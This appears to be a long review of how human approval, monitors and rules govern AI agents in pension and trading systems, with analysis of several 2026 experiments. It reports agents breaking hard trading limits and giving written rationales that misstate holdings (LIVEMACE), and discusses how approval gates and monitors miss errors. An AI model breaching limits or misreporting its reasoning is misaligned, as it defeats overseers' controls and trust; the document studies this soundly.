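| Design | People settle in advance | People decide case by case | Proceeds without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ang and colleagues | The IPS, with its hard and soft limits | The final portfolio, each missed target, and material changes to the agents | All the analysis, and minor changes to the agents |
| Aldridge and Krawciw | The objective that the agent pursues | What to do after an alarm | Ordinary decisions within the limits |
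| Kang and colleagues | The rules and risk thresholds | High-risk and uncertain actions, with two approvers for the riskiest | Routine actions within the rules |
| Zarei and colleagues | The coverage level and the loss budget formula | Nothing | Every trade, after any correction by the gate |

A fund could combine these designs, for example by putting the certificate underneath a committee or running a drift monitor on the agents that write the committee's memo. But the designs can catch different kinds of mistakes. The proposal to move 50 million from equities to bonds just before the employer pays in 50 million for bonds illustrates the difference.

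The trade would almost certainly pass the conformal certificate, because selling equities lowers the worst-case loss. The drift monitor would raise no alert, since the agent is behaving as it always has. In the 44-agent pipeline, the proposal would reach the committee, but the agents writing the memo would have no information about the payment, and no missed target would draw attention to it. Under dual control, two people would have to approve the trade if the fund's rules counted 50 million as high-risk. In the last two cases, the outcome depends on whether someone involved remembers what the employer said and thinks to mention it.

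## The argument that agents should not be the source of domain knowledge

In the pension fund example, only people knew about the employer's payment, and the agents would not have learned of it by sharing their work differently. Some writers go further and hold that, as a general rule, the knowledge behind an allocation should come from people. They argue that people should supply and own the methods and the judgement, and that the agent should retrieve, compute, draft and execute within them. Owning a method here means being able to explain it, change it and answer for its results.

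Sury, in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, comes closest to saying this outright. He teaches finance at the University of Texas at Austin, and he thinks the funds that use language models well treat them as fast, well-read junior researchers that read, flag and draft but "do not decide". An opinion article, CFA Institute's *Decision Architecture* (2026), likewise reserves interpreting evidence and exercising judgement for people. Neither says that people must also supply the methods. A risk and security practitioner does say so in a conference talk, AI Engineer's *Your LLM Ran Out of Knowledge* (2025), where he proposes that experts write the rules and the model applies them, but his examples are negotiations and geopolitics. The full thesis is therefore a reconstruction from people who each hold part of it. It rests on five premises:

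1. Nobody can cleanly test a model's market knowledge on the past, because the model may have read how the past turned out.
2. Much valuable knowledge is private or unwritten, so models never learned it.
3. Firms that use the same model share its views and crowd into the same trades.
4. An approver who relies on the agent's knowledge cannot check the agent.
5. The person accountable for a decision must be able to give the reasons for it.

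Researchers argue directly for the premises about testing, unwritten knowledge and crowding. The other two premises are inferred from designs and guidance that seem to assume them.

### Testing a model on a past it has read about

Investors usually judge a method by a backtest, which applies it to old data. This test is unreliable when a language model makes the decisions, because the model's training text may include the outcomes, a problem called look-ahead bias.

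Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared the agents' total returns over half a year in 2021 and half a year in 2024, chosen because the market rose by similar amounts (13.8% and 13.4%). Returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period. They also quizzed three models on past markets, and average accuracy ranged from 85% for share prices to 93% for how shares had reacted to events. When they altered the agents' inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing past prices with random ones, 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same.

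The quiz is direct evidence of memorisation. The fall in returns is weaker evidence, because it compares only two periods and the agents may have suited the earlier one for reasons other than memorisation. The paper also describes returns as collapsing to "a statistical zero", and Sury repeats this claim, but a fall of 50% to 72% leaves 28% to 50% of the return.

Yan, Tang and colleagues measured the bias more cleanly in *DatedGPT* (2026). They trained twelve small models from scratch, each on data collected up to a different yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Each model rated the following year's headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's shares, and the researchers compared the ratings with the next day's returns. A rise of one standard deviation in the rating was associated with an extra return of 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The figure rose to 33.0 when the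 2024 model rated the headlines from all years, so hindsight accounted for about a seventh of that model's apparent skill.

To isolate the hindsight, Yan and colleagues split the 2024 model's rating *b* into the rating *f* from the model without hindsight and the difference between them:

*b* = *f* + (*b* − *f*).

The difference helped to predict returns, which it should not have done if the 2024 model had gained nothing from training on text about later events. One standard deviation of the difference was associated with 26.4 basis points of return, far more than chance would explain.

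These results confirm the bias but also limit the premise, because the models without hindsight still predicted returns. A developer can avoid the bias when testing a model's market knowledge by training a model for the purpose. That is practical for small models that rate daily headlines, but it would be much more expensive for the large models that agents run on. Twelve years of data also contain very few independent tests of a decision such as how much of a pension fund to hold in bonds.

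Cheaper remedies solve less of the problem. Some researchers remove company names from headlines so that a model can't recognise the companies, as *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) describes. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) search for a prompt that makes a model recall past outcomes, then reduce the influence of those memories on its answers. The correction cut one model's average backtested return by 67%. Across eleven models, it raised the correlation between rankings before and after the training cutoff from 0.78 to 0.85, a useful but modest improvement. Telling a model to avoid look-ahead bias does little, according to *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), because an instruction can't stop a trading strategy from using future data that the test software exposes. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) therefore uses programs to check the data and backtest each agent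 builds, and fails any run that uses information from after the decision date.

People have hindsight too. An analyst who writes a rule for crises today knows what happened in 2008, and may have tried fifty versions before finding one that worked. *What survives honest evaluation?* adjusts results for the number of versions tried, and evaluates a human trader's system the same way. The premise therefore supports using methods that someone has written down and frozen, which can at least be tested on later events, rather than human knowledge as such.

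Giving the model a human method doesn't remove the bias if the model still picks the shares. *GuruAgents* (2025) put the philosophies of famous investors into prompts and reported growth of 42.2% a year for the Warren Buffett version. If any of the test period came before the model's training cutoff, the model could have done well under almost any philosophy by picking shares whose rise was recorded in its training data.

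### The model as a measuring instrument

Sury's answer is to have language models measure text rather than predict whether shares will rise. His students use them to score transcripts of companies' earnings calls for hedging, tone and contradictions between the prepared remarks and the answers to questions. He compares the model to a ruler, which someone can use to measure the heights of old buildings without knowing which ones later commanded high rents. A researcher can then test whether height predicted rent. People choose what to measure and decide what the measurements imply.

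He admits that some hindsight remains. A model may rate a finance chief's 2019 remarks as evasive partly because its training data includes later articles about what happened next. He expects this to be worse for large companies, which attract more commentary, and suggests checking the scores on companies that few analysts follow. The reasoning is plausible, but he gives no figures for how much hindsight remains or how well the scores predict anything.

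*Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) describes a similar system. One agent reads headlines and returns a sentiment score, which has a nominal weight of 0.15 in the formula that ranks shares. A second agent scores the economy, and the software averages that score equally with one calculated from numbers. This agent also recommends a course of action, which the software reports but does not act on. Because ordinary code combines the scores, a reviewer can see how much an agent's score can move the portfolio. The scores could still introduce hindsight into a backtest.

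The system in *Profit Mirage* also has the model write a trading strategy as code rather than make individual forecasts, and the code uses only the data supplied. This should reduce recall of particular prices, but the model could still write code that favors the kinds of strategy it remembers doing well.

### Knowledge that no model has read

The speaker in the AI Engineer talk uses a corporate takeover to explain what knowledge models lack. Newspapers report that one company wants to buy another, and later they report the outcome. Hardly anyone publishes what the negotiators said to each other, so a model doesn't learn how they handled the deal. The speaker blames his own profession for not writing things down.

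*KnowPilot* (Xi, Nie et al., 2026) distinguishes private documents from experts' tacit knowledge. A firm can give an agent access to internal files, but someone must first draw tacit knowledge out of an expert. The employer's payment was a simple fact that a one-line note would have conveyed to the agents.

Access to private records alone may not be enough, however. In one run of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), a simulation in which agents manage a company's money, the agent began by checking the bank balance and two market interest rates and running a cash forecast. It opened none of the company's financial documents. This is a single example, but it suggests that someone also has to tell the agent which private records matter and when to read them.

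The clearest example of tacit knowledge in investing comes from Dhar and Sedoc (2025), in *DBOT*. Their system values companies in the manner of Aswath Damodaran, a well-known expert on valuation. Damodaran judged its report on the Chinese carmaker BYD to be "for the most part, well done", though too long. When they asked what was missing, he gave three questions that he would have started from:

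- Will the move to electric cars go as smoothly as people predict?
- What part does the Chinese government play?
- Will the market split into cheap and expensive cars, leaving BYD with the cheap ones?

The answers could change the sales and profit margin forecasts that the valuation depends on. DBOT couldn't produce comparable questions on its own, and Dhar and Sedoc expect an expert to supply them for the foreseeable future. Damodaran says his students find this hard too. So the example supports relying on a few experienced people, but it gives no reason to think that an average committee member would have asked better questions than DBOT.

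### Ways of putting people's knowledge into agents

The simplest way for people to supply domain knowledge is to write instructions. The speaker in the AI Engineer talk gives the model lists of what it must and must not do, such as keeping at least three independent sources of any critical resource. In his demonstration, the model rejected one of its own scenarios because it broke a rule, which shows that the rule had an effect but not that it was a good rule. Skill files, like those in the 44-agent pipeline, work similarly. *FinSkillBench* (2026) found that agents gained from skill files that people had curated, but very little from files the agents wrote themselves.

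FundaPod, a research system for portfolio managers, tries to capture how a particular investor thinks. Zhu, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *FundaPod*, call the process persona distillation. It has four steps:

1. Extract decision rules and matters of style from public material, such as shareholder letters and interviews.
2. Have a language model use these to fill in a fixed template covering traits, investment rules, attitude to risk and preferred evidence.
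3. Turn the result into a specification that states what the agent needs as input and what it produces.
4. Package the specification with default workflows and settings, so that the system can run it.

The manager can edit the output of every step. The fixed template makes investors comparable and keeps the model from choosing which of their traits to record. The process takes minutes, while writing a persona by hand can take hours. But the result is approximate, and Zhu and colleagues haven't yet measured how faithful the personas are or how good the research they produce is. The process begins with published material, so it can't capture what an investor never put into words. A model also interprets that material in the second step, so a manager who doesn't check the template may be using the model's interpretation of Buffett.

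DBOT takes its valuation method from an expert, Damodaran. Dhar and Sedoc first asked ChatGPT whether to buy several investments. It said yes to BYD and no to Nvidia, then reversed both answers minutes later when they reworded the question. They next fine-tuned GPT-4o on Damodaran's blog, but this reproduced his writing style without his analysis. In the final design, the agents use his spreadsheet, which values a company from four main inputs: sales growth, operating margin, cost of capital, and sales per dollar of capital invested. In November 2024, this produced a value of $420 a share for BYD, with alternative scenarios between $417 and $468.

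Dhar and Sedoc say that DBOT's valuations are stable enough to backtest. Stability makes a backtest repeatable, but it doesn't remove hindsight. In a backtest of BYD in 2020, the language model interpreting the news and adjusting the inputs would already have been trained on text about the company's later success.

KnowPilot, a system by Xi and colleagues, collects knowledge while an expert works. It drafts a document, records the expert's rewrites, instructions and polished phrases, and reuses these records in similar tasks. In tests across 24 fields, an automatic grader rated its articles about as highly as those of a rival system that took roughly three times as long. These were writing tasks, and allocating money may be different. An edit shows what an expert changed but often not why. If a credit officer softens the wording of a loan memo out of habit, the system will store the habit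 along with any real expertise. It also has little to draw on until the expert has used it for a while.

### Crowding when firms share a source

Sury worries more about crowding than about misleading backtests. He cites Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance professor, who found that agents built on similar architectures behaved in correlated ways. If dozens of funds feed the same company announcements to the same two or three models, Sury expects the funds to end up with the same positions. CFA Institute has advised investment professionals to use models from several sources and keep some analytical ability of their own.

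Aldridge and Krawciw's crowding simulation used artificial data. As a real precedent, they cite August 2007, when one or more large quantitative funds had to sell and losses spread to many independently managed funds with similar holdings. People had chosen those funds' methods, long before the current language models existed. Aldridge and Krawciw also cite simulations in which trading programs that learn by trial and error kept profits above competitive levels without any agreement between them. Programs from different owners can apparently converge after deployment.

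So human methods don't prevent crowding, and they can cause it when everyone gets them from the same place. FundaPod can load a public skill pack that encodes Buffett's approach. If a hundred funds load it, they will probably look for the same companies. A fund with a private method can still resemble its competitors if they all use the same model to weigh the evidence at each step. The premise therefore supports using varied methods and varied models to apply them, more than it supports having people rather than agents devise the methods.

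### Checking an agent against its own source

FundaPod keeps its agents from seeing each other's reasoning because a group that shares information too early may agree without adding any knowledge. The same concern applies to a human approver who reviews an agent's proposal using only what the agent supplied.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer with independent knowledge misses 20% of the errors, so 2% of all decisions are errors that get through. Now suppose the reviewer learned everything about the subject from the agent's own source and so misses every error. That figure rises to 10%, even though the approval step is still there and the log may look the same.

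Most real cases would fall between the two. If a share *s* of the errors comes from a source that the reviewer also relies on, and the reviewer misses all of those and 20% of the rest, the fraction of decisions that are wrong and get through is

0.10 × (*s* + 0.20 × (1 − *s*)).

| Share of errors from a common source | Wrong decisions that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Half | 6% |
| All | 10% |

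The calculation depends on the reviewer's knowledge being independent of the agent's, but that knowledge doesn't have to come from a person. A second model with different training and data might supply some of it. A human approver is useful here only to the extent that they know something the agent doesn't or can work something out another way.

FundaPod links each claim in a memo to a stored source, such as a company filing, so a manager can check whether the source supports the claim. The links are less help with omissions. A memo could cite every figure correctly but leave out the Chinese government's role in BYD, and only someone who already knew about that role could notice.

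### Being able to give the reasons

Gong argues that asset managers' fiduciary duty to act in their clients' interests limits how far agents can act alone, and that most portfolio decisions need explicit human approval. Zhu and colleagues want investment research to remain defensible after the memo is written. Both seem to assume that a responsible person can explain the decision, which is a separate matter from who is legally liable for it.

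An agent's written rationale is not enough to show that a decision is justified. Dhar and Sedoc had the agent DBOT write one optimistic and one pessimistic report on BYD from the same numbers, and both were convincing. An approver who has read only one of those reports can repeat its reasons without knowing whether they justify the decision. Asking for the opposite report would be an easy way to find out how much of the case depends on the writing.

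It doesn't follow that the accountable person must have supplied the knowledge. Pension trustees rely on actuaries to estimate what the fund will owe, and few trustees could do that work themselves. They can still explain why they chose the actuary, which assumptions matter most, and what would change their minds. A trustee could meet the same standard with a method that an agent proposed. The premise requires people to understand and accept the reasons, which demands less of them than the thesis does.

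### The case for letting agents supply methods

Ang and colleagues think that the scarcest resource in institutional investing is people's time and attention. They estimate that a chief investment officer can properly oversee perhaps 10 to 15 departments, and that an analyst can cover 10 to 20 companies in depth. If people have to supply every method, a fund can use only the methods its staff have time to learn. Ang and colleagues describe people's role moving from choosing how to estimate returns, to choosing which portfolio methods to run, to writing the investment policy statement (IPS) that governs all of it. People then set the objectives and limits, and agents supply much of the rest.

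Their researcher agent, which looks for new methods, gives the argument some support. In the March 2026 run, though, it proposed a method from a 2008 paper. The method was missing from the owners' list, but people had already devised and published it. Finding a neglected method is valuable, and a person can study the paper before approving its use.

Experts also have biases, and an agent that successfully copies an expert will copy those too. Damodaran acknowledges that value investors, who buy shares that look cheap against a company's worth, tend to sell their biggest winners too early. He sold both Nvidia and Facebook too soon. An agent that faithfully copied his method would probably do the same across every company in an index. Dhar and Sedoc point out that the bias can at least be measured in a system that applies the method consistently, but is harder to measure in a person who makes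 a few decisions a year.

A more basic difficulty for the thesis is that nobody can draw a firm line between applying a method and supplying knowledge. Damodaran's spreadsheet determines how sales growth affects BYD's value, but DBOT's agents help choose the growth figure. People gave the growth-share agent in the 44-agent pipeline six methods, and the agent decided how much weight to give each. In both cases people supplied the method, but the model's view of the market still shaped the answer. Even the effect of a skill file is hard to classify. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) separated written procedures from software tools and found that the source of the benefit varied by task.

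Designers can make the line firmer by fixing the weights in code, as *Inside the Trading Loop* does. They then lose some of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive, since a fixed weight of 0.15 applies whether the day's headlines are trivial or report a bank failure.

### What survives, by kind of knowledge

The argument that agents should not be the source of domain knowledge is weakest for facts, because agents may already retrieve facts under it, including private ones that someone has recorded and given them access to. Agents can't retrieve what nobody has recorded yet, which is a good reason to ask approvers what they know before showing them a proposal.

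The argument is roughly right about who should own a method, but too strict about where the method can come from. The evidence on look-ahead bias is a reason not to trust a model's unaided market views based on a backtest, but it is no reason to reject a method only because an agent found it. An owner can write such a method down, freeze it, test it on later data, and learn enough to explain it. Crowding is another reason not to get every method from one supplier, whether a model or a famous investor.

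Judgement about objectives stays with the board whether or not the five premises hold, because data can't settle what the objectives should be. The case for leaving judgement about exceptions to humans is weaker. Experts such as Damodaran still ask questions that DBOT misses, but the evidence is one expert's comments on one report from a system built on 2024 models, and newer models may miss fewer of these questions.

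The premise about checking is the strongest. It applies to facts, methods and judgement, and it holds even if the agent usually knows more than the approver. A fund could let an agent supply most of the knowledge and still have a useful approval step, as long as the approver has some source of knowledge that the agent did not provide.

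## Experiments on agents given different knowledge and authority

If people should supply the methods, agents ought to do better with human-written methods than with their own. Researchers can test this by giving the same models the same tasks and changing only the instructions. They can also keep the instructions fixed and change how much of the decision the agent controls. Several 2026 experiments do one or the other, but most score calculations or simulated outcomes rather than real investments.

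### Skill files written by people and by agents

*FinSkillBench* gave nine language models 12 kinds of investment task in portfolio construction, risk management and the analysis of company accounts, all based on the same 30 large US companies. It had three conditions:

- **No skill files.** The agent received only the task.
- **Curated skill files.** The agent could open a package that people had written for the field, with formulas, procedures, warnings about common mistakes, and tested scripts for the calculations.
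- **Self-generated skill files.** The agent had to write one to three skill documents before answering, then reload and use them.

Each agent had at most 12 turns per task. Software scored the agent's answer from 0 to 1 against a hidden solution. The averages below leave out one model, Phi-4, which scored zero on all 1,980 of its attempts.

| Field | No skill files | Curated | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
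| Portfolio construction | 0.307 | 0.585 | 0.301 |
| Risk management | 0.269 | 0.486 | 0.303 |
| Company accounts | 0.458 | 0.512 | 0.454 |
| All tasks | 0.366 | 0.528 | 0.371 |

Curated files raised the average score by 0.162, with a 95% interval from 0.152 to 0.171. Self-generated files raised it by 0.005, which could easily be chance. The agents that wrote their own files processed about twice as much text per task.

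The gain from curated files varied a great deal between tasks. The average score rose from 0.247 to 0.719 when agents had to find the best portfolio with no limits on its holdings, but stayed at 0.68 when they had to put figures from company filings into a standard form. Unlike the filing task, the portfolio task needs a long calculation. A table of how 30 shares move together contains 900 numbers, and agents that copied it into a calculation got the last few digits wrong, which was enough to change the answer. The curated scripts read the table directly, which means that much of what the "skill" supplied was reliable calculation.

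The design can't separate the contribution of that calculator from that of the written knowledge, because agents without skill files also had no finance tools. *FinSkillBench* acknowledges this and proposes a follow-up in which four groups would get the documents, the tools, both or neither. The scoring probably adds to the effect, because many of the hidden solutions came from standard optimisation software and the curated package included software of the same kind. The experiment is a fair test of whether an agent can carry out a method that its owner has chosen, but it doesn't test whether the method makes money.

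A repeat with eight models in a different agent framework, Hermes Agent, produced a gain twice as large, from 0.354 to 0.679. The same curated files raised GLM-5.1's score by 0.011 in the first framework and by 0.383 in Hermes. One likely reason is that Hermes loaded the scripts as ready-made functions, while agents in the first framework had to find and run them. A firm that has its experts write skill files should also check that its agents use them.

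*FinSkillBench* extends an earlier and more general benchmark, SkillsBench (2026), which by its account covered 86 tasks in 11 fields. In SkillsBench, curated skills raised pass rates by about 16 percentage points on average, while self-generated skills brought no average gain. The same pattern appeared in both benchmarks, but the similarity between the 16-point gain and the 0.162 above is partly luck, since the first is based on tasks passed and the second includes partial credit.

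The agents in *FinSkillBench* had to write their files and solve the task within the same 12 turns, with no chance to test or correct a draft, while the people who wrote the curated files could test them beforehand. These results therefore do not establish that people write better instructions than agents do. *FinSkillBench* acknowledges that self-generated files might help if agents kept them from one task to the next and improved them.

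### Detailed and general instructions for an investment team

In *Toward Expert Investment Teams*, Miyazaki, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) varied how precisely they specified the agents' work. They built a team of seven agents on GPT-4o: four analysts, a sector specialist, an economist and a portfolio manager. Each month the team scored 100 of Japan's largest companies. The system then bought shares in the highest-scoring companies and bet against an equal number of the lowest-scoring ones, so that market-wide movements largely cancelled out.

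Two of the analysts had a fine-grained and a coarse version. In the fine-grained version, the price analyst received standard indicators that code had already calculated, such as how unusual the latest price was:

*Z* = (*P* − *μ*)/*σ*,

where *P* is the price and *μ* and *σ* are its average and standard deviation over 20 days. In the coarse version, the analyst received a year of daily prices and had to make sense of them. Similarly, the accounts analyst received either ratios such as return on equity or the raw sales, profit and debt figures.

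Miyazaki and colleagues found that the fine-grained tasks significantly improved risk-adjusted returns. Their test ran from September 2023, just after the model's training data ended, to November 2025, so look-ahead bias is a much smaller worry than in most backtests. They also found that it mattered whether the analysts' output matched what the portfolio manager agent tended to act on.

The result is consistent with the view that experts should choose the methods, but it could also be explained by language models being bad at calculating a 20-day average from a long column of prices. A third version of the test could separate the two explanations by naming the indicators but leaving the agent to calculate them. The test also has only 27 monthly returns from one market. The researchers ran the model several times and took the median, which makes its answers steadier but adds no market history.

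### Advice or control over the cash reserve

*Inside the Trading Loop* is the clearest experiment on authority, because the stock-picking rule stayed the same while the agents' role changed. The rule buys the ten shares whose prices have risen most strongly over the past one and three months. Two agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 can add to it, one scoring company news and the other scoring the economy. The experiment compared three versions:

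- **L0:** formulas replace both agents.
- **L1:** the agents' scores feed into the formulas that set share weights and the cash reserve.
- **L2:** the news scores work as in L1, but the economy agent's recommended action sets the cash reserve directly.

These versions don't match Han's four authority levels, because no person approves trades in the replays and the agent's output passes only through code before a trade is made. L2 is closest to autonomous action, but its agent controls only a single number. The researchers replayed each version over 119 trading days from March to August 2026, along with versions that used no agents and held a constant share of the portfolio in cash.

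| Version | Return | Difference from L0 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no model input | 56.4% | | |
| L1, advisory scores | 55.5% | −0.8 | −4.6 to +3.5 |
| L2, agent sets the cash reserve | 58.7% | +2.3 | −3.1 to +15.6 |
| Constant 0% cash | 61.3% | +4.9 | −4.3 to +34.7 |
| Constant 5% cash | 59.0% | +2.6 | −2.9 to +16.2 |
| Constant 20% cash | 49.5% | −6.9 | −42.2 to +4.7 |

L2 did slightly better than L0, but so did a constant 5% reserve. The economy agent could set the reserve at 0%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 40%. It chose 5% on 113 of the 117 days with a usable answer and 10% on the other four, so always holding 5% does almost the same thing without an agent. The portfolio rose over the period, so versions with less cash earned more. A constant 10% reserve matched L0 almost exactly, which suggests that L2's small advantage came from holding about five percentage points less cash.

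Every interval includes zero because 119 days is a short time for such a volatile portfolio. To calculate the intervals, the researchers redrew the 119 days at random 10,000 times and compared the versions on each draw. The versions held much the same shares, so a smaller cash reserve mostly magnified whatever those shares did. In a draw with more of the bad days, the version with less cash lost. A rough calculation shows how weak the evidence is even for the portfolio as a whole. The Sharpe ratio *S* is a portfolio's average yearly return divided by its volatility. Over *T* years, the average return divided by its own uncertainty is about

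*t* = *S*√*T*.

L0 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.99 over 119 trading days, or 0.47 of a year, which gives a *t*-statistic of about 1.4. Researchers usually want about 2 before they rule out chance. The data therefore can't establish that these shares had a positive average return, let alone the effect of holding slightly more of them.

In another check, the researchers made every version act on its assessments one trading day late, and L0's return rose from 56.4% to 72.0%. Using older information shouldn't raise the return by 16 points, and a change that large from a one-day delay makes the two-point gap between L0 and L2 look like noise.

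*Inside the Trading Loop* also reports that a paper account, which trades at market prices with pretend money, gained 34.5% while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. The account ran on the fallback formulas throughout, with no model input, so its return is not evidence about the agents. The gain came from a rule that people wrote for buying recent winners, during months when that rule did well. The account also fell 26.8% from its peak, compared with 6.3% for the fund, and had a lower Sharpe ratio.

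### Authority on paper and authority in practice

The replays are more informative about how much influence each agent had. Under L1 both agents were advisers, but their influence differed greatly. The news agent handled about 130 requests a day and accounted for nearly all of the estimated model bill. It never changed which shares the system held, and in an archive check it never moved any share's weight by more than 0.09 percentage points. The formula picks its ten shares before the news scores enter the calculation, so no score could remove a company from the portfolio that day.

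The economy agent handled one request a day and changed the cash reserve on 31 of the 119 days. On 13 March the formula's score for the economy was 42.3 and the agent's was 48.3. Averaging them raised the score by three points to 45.3, just above the threshold of 45, so the target reserve fell from 20% to 10% and a tenth of the portfolio moved into shares. On most other days a similar opinion would have changed nothing, because the score was further from a threshold.

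A risk officer would have learned very little about what each agent controlled from knowing that both were "advisory." Comparing the portfolios the system produces with and without each agent's input gives a much better idea. A fund could make this comparison before deciding which agents' outputs need human approval.

Control through a recommended action was also fragile. The researchers repeated the economy requests with a shorter answer form that left out the written explanations. The agent's scores barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two sets, but it recommended the 10% reserve on 60 of 119 days, up from four. Under L2 this would have raised the average reserve from about 5% to about 7.5%. Someone who shortened the form to save money would have unintentionally changed the fund's asset allocation, and a rule that requires approval only for large edits might well have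 let that edit through. The developers decided not to give the agent control of the cash reserve.

### Running a company's finances for 11 years

The agent in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* has much more authority. It manages the money of a simulated consumer lending company for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash, and nobody has to approve its decisions. Each month it can make up to 20 enquiries about the company or the market, then take one action. It can close the books, which produces accurate accounts, ask investors or lenders for money, or do nothing. A funding request may fail, and the money from a successful one arrives one to six months later. If cash drops below zero, the run ends with a score of zero. A company that survives scores

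5 × last year's revenue + cash − $5,000 × number of enquiries.

Eleven models and two finance professionals took part, one professional with more than 8 years of experience and the other with more than 14. The table shows averages over all runs for the professionals and four of the models.

| | Survived | Score ($m) | Capital raised ($m) | Months closing the books | Months doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
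| Finance professionals | 100% | 152.2 | 207.1 | 94.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 78.8 | 92.4 | 28.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 50% | 26.1 | 61.9 | 10.0% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 16.0 | 25.9 | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.6% | 99.1% |

The paper reports that models survived in 16% of runs, though the rates it lists for the 11 models average 19%. Five models did not survive any run. The best model was one of the smallest, with about a fortieth as many parameters as Qwen3.5-397B, which is in the same family.

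The professionals raised a lot of money in the first 20 months, while investors were willing, and closed the books in almost every month when they weren't raising more. Most of the agents failed between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions worsened for the company and they had no reserves. GPT-5.4 studied the company in the first month and then did almost nothing until the cash ran out. Qwen3.5-397B kept making optimistic forecasts and put off raising money until it was nearly too late.

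An expert could probably write that strategy down in three lines. The agents got no such advice, so we can't tell whether they lacked the knowledge or would have failed to act on it anyway. Adding a group of agents with a short skill file from the professionals would take little effort and would connect this benchmark to the question of who should supply domain knowledge.

The failures also expose a weakness in approval gates, which only work on proposed actions. GPT-5.4 hardly ever proposed one, so a finance committee that had to approve every funding request would have received almost nothing to approve while the company ran out of money. A trigger based on the state of the company would have worked better, such as one that alerts a person when cash falls below a year's spending. The same applies to a pension fund whose agent fails to propose a rebalance.

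The human baseline was only two people, and they may have had an advantage. The paper lists the same years of experience for them as for the two experts who checked the simulator's realism, so they could be the same people. If so, they already knew something about how the simulation behaved. Most of the models had only about five runs each, and newer models may do better. But the gap between never failing and usually failing is too wide for these problems to explain easily.

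### A definition of done

*When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) provides some evidence from healthcare on what a short, specific set of instructions can do. Johnson and Naimi gave agents 25 prior-authorization tasks, in which a medical provider asks an insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The agents worked in simulated medical and insurance systems, and a task counted as a success only if the final records passed every required check.

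Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 24% of the tasks without help and on 40% when given a general operating procedure of about 5,200 characters. Johnson and Naimi then added a definition of done for each task, which stated what the finished case had to contain. They based it on the case's own policy and published standards, without using the answer key. Success on a single attempt rose to 68% (17 of 25 tasks). They also report 84%, but that figure comes from choosing among five attempts.

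This result comes from outside finance, and the samples are small. The 95% intervals overlap, at roughly 48% to 83% with the definition of done and 23% to 59% with the general procedure. The agents given the definition also received general advice about making decisions, which may account for part of the gain. A newer model, Opus 5, reached 72% with the same kind of help. On another set of 25 tasks, in care management, agents did better with the general procedure (56%) than with the specific one (40%). The long procedure did not reliably help weaker models, while a one-sentence instruction to check that changes had been saved raised successes from 2 in 20 to 4 in 20.

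The experiment is mostly about knowledge, despite the title. The "governance" consisted of text in the agent's instructions, and no person approved or blocked anything during the task. The closest equivalent in finance is probably a loan application, where the bank's credit policy lists the documents and ratios that a complete file must contain. Nobody can write a comparable definition of done for the split between equities and bonds, because a policy can specify what the memo must include but not which allocation will turn out to be right.

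### A month of trading at live prices

Testing agents as events unfold removes look-ahead bias, because the outcomes haven't happened yet. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models trading six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares from 13 April to 13 May 2026, with live prices but no real money. The agents made decisions every four hours. The researchers compared a basic agent with versions that had more tools, a lasting memory, a set of trading rules, or a team of specialist agents.

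Like the IPS in the 44-agent pipeline, the rules combine hard limits with softer preferences. The agents received the rules as instructions, and a program measured how well their decisions complied.

| Model | Hard-rule pass rate | Return over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 88.8% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.7% | 5.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 83.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61.3% | 4.4% |

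None of the models came close to complying fully with the rules. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned nearly the same return, but GPT-5.4 broke hard rules far more often, and a board that looked only at returns would have rated them equally. In many breaches, the agents knew about the limit on any single asset but made mistakes adding up their existing holdings, new orders and price changes. This is good evidence for putting hard limits in separate software that checks each order, rather than trusting an agent that has read the rules.

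Written explanations also did not reliably show whether the rules had been followed. DeepSeek-V3.2 mostly followed them, but it often showed little sign of checking them, and some of its reasoning relied on the wrong portfolio holdings. An approver reading that reasoning might have rejected acceptable trades or approved them for incorrect reasons.

The version with a memory let agents build up their own knowledge over a month, which *FinSkillBench* did not allow. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but stored only one entry. Gemini-3.1-Pro stored 93 entries, which an automatic judge rated highly, but it made the poorest use of what it had stored. Compared with the same models without a memory, all five had smaller losses on their worst days, while returns improved for two and got worse for three. This is somewhat more encouraging than the result for self-generated skill files because the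 worst losses shrank for every model, but the test covered only one month of one market.

Working as a team didn't reliably help either. It raised returns by 2.5 to 3.7 points for three of the four models with results but lowered them by 4.4 points for Qwen3-Max. All four had larger peak-to-trough losses. GPT-5.4 relied almost entirely on one specialist, so a system designed with several agents may in practice use the views of only one or two.

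Zhao and colleagues also looked at how stable the rankings were over the month. Pairs of models swapped places on cumulative return between 19 and 29 times, depending on the version, but at most eight times on the measures of how well they used tools, memory, rules or teamwork. A month therefore seems long enough to learn something about how an agent behaves, but too short to learn which agent invests best.

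### A fair contest between human and agent authors

The experiments on knowledge support giving agents tested procedures, working code and a clear statement of what the result should contain, but they are much weaker evidence that people must write these materials. In *FinSkillBench*, the people who wrote them had more time than the agents and a chance to test their work. Miyazaki and colleagues compared two kinds of human instruction but did not test agents that chose their own indicators. The CFO benchmark compared people with agents but did not compare agents with and without those people's advice.

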